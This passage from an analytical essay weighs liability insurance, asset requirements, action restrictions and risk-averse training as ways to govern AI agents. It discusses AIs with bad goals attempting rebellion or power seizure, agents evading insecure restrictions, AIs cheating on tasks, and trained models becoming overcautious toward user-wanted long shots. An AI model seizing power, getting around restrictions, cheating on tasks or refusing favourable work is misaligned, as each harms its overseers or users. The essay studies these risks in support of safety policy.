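Compulsory insurance deals with this better because it can stop the harmful bets without stopping long shots in general. A fair premium for the original bet would be 3. With the stake of 1, the investor would pay 4 for an average payoff of 2, and so would turn the bet down. If the chance of harm were only 0.1%, the premium would be 0.3 and the bet would still earn 0.7 on average.

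But Shavell points out that insurance can make companies less careful if the insurer can't see what they do. An insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has a safety device, but not how well its operators are trained. Similarly, an insurer of AI agents might find it easier to check whether a company keeps logs than whether anyone reads them.

Very rare disasters are also hard to price, for the same reason that startup returns are hard to predict. If the size of harms follows a power law with k at or below 1, the average harm is infinite and no premium would cover it. Insurers could cap their payments, but the public would then bear the worst losses.

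A government could instead require companies to own enough to pay for the damage they might cause. In another of Shavell's examples, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but the average loss is about $100,000 because accidents are rare. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily afford the average loss. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that asset requirements and compulsory insurance can both exclude people with few assets. This matters more where payoffs are skewed, because a company that later becomes very large may have almost no money when it starts.

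If investors had to pay for harm beyond their stake, liability would fall on people who have money, and Shavell expects this to reduce risk if those investors can also control the company. But a portfolio of 100 of the bets above earns 100 on average, so a single harm of 300 would cancel the average profit of three portfolios. Investors might respond by avoiding small companies they can't supervise, including harmless ones.

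### Limits on what agents may do

Rules can also restrict actions directly, for example by keeping an agent off the internet or requiring a person to approve every purchase. Unlike liability, they work even if the company has no money.

Suppose a rule prevents nine-tenths of the harm in the example but also a tenth of the successes. Society's average loss of 2 becomes a gain of 0.5, while the investor's gain falls from 1 to 0.8. The rule is worthwhile for society, but the investor has no financial reason to adopt it.

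The value lost by blocking some attempts is harder to predict when results are skewed. At k = 1.3, the top 1% of attempts hold about 35% of the value, so a rule that blocks one attempt in 100 could remove almost none of the total or more than a third of it. The loss depends on whether the best results come from the same unusual actions as the worst accidents. An agent looking for a proof loses little if it can't send emails, whereas one building a company could hardly work without contacting strangers.

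Shavell adds that safety rules are only as good as the regulator's ability to write them. A company that follows them also doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Agents may also get around a restriction that isn't secure, as the Hugging Face break-in illustrates.

### Agents that avoid large gambles

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose changing the agents' attitude to risk instead. They would train an AI so that each extra dollar it controls matters less to it than the last. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The aim is to make an AI with bad goals prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize power.

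Their example uses this formula for the value of having w dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The value never exceeds 1, however large w becomes. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it almost unlimited resources and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. The rebellion is then worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks people are 51% likely to keep a promise to pay it for cooperating, a promise of about $394 is enough to make cooperation more attractive. Spread over time at a 10% yearly interest rate, that is about 10 cents a day.

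An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half of the universe's resources. But a much more risk-averse AI might prefer stealing a few dollars with near certainty to receiving a larger, less certain payment.

This attitude would be disastrous in a venture investor. With the formula above, an agent risking its own money would demand at least these chances of success, even if the prize were unlimited:

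| Amount at risk | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|
| $1 | 1% |
| $10 | 10% |
| $50 | 39% |
| $200 | 86% |

It would refuse any bet with a 5% chance of success that cost more than about $5.

Thornley and MacAskill answer that the agent should be cautious only about its own resources. Its owner could pay it so that it was neutral about risks with the owner's money, much as hedge funds use bonuses to get cautious traders to take more risk. For example, paying the agent $0.90 for a 10x result, $9.43 for 100x and $230 for 1,000x would make each result ten times as valuable to the agent as the one before. But no payment could make 10,000x ten times as valuable as 1,000x, because that would take the value above the agent's maximum of 1. The owner would have to accept a ceiling on the results that count, and at k = 1.3 a ceiling of 1,000x leaves out about 10% of the value.

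In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to be cautious on low-stakes gambles, then tested it on enormous ones. The model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% after training with the best methods, which they consider too inconsistent for a reliable safeguard. Another version of the study reports that the caution partly spread from the model's own money to money held for a user, which could make an agent reject long shots that the user wants.

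In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead described the desired attitude in statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as if those statements were always in front of them. The models became more risk-averse, though two learned the attitude much less readily. In one test where the better choice was a favourable gamble, the largest model was too cautious every time.

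All four models also showed a stronger preference for short-term rewards. If larger agents changed in the same way, they would be worse suited to research that takes years to produce results. Both studies used hypothetical choices, so they can't show what an agent would do with a real opportunity to seize power.

Risk aversion also protects less as AI systems become more capable, because a risk-averse AI could still prefer rebelling to being paid if it was almost certain the rebellion would succeed. Training AIs to be risk-averse might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, since those agents don't seem to have been after resources. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that an AI can be cautious about resources and still cheat on its tasks.
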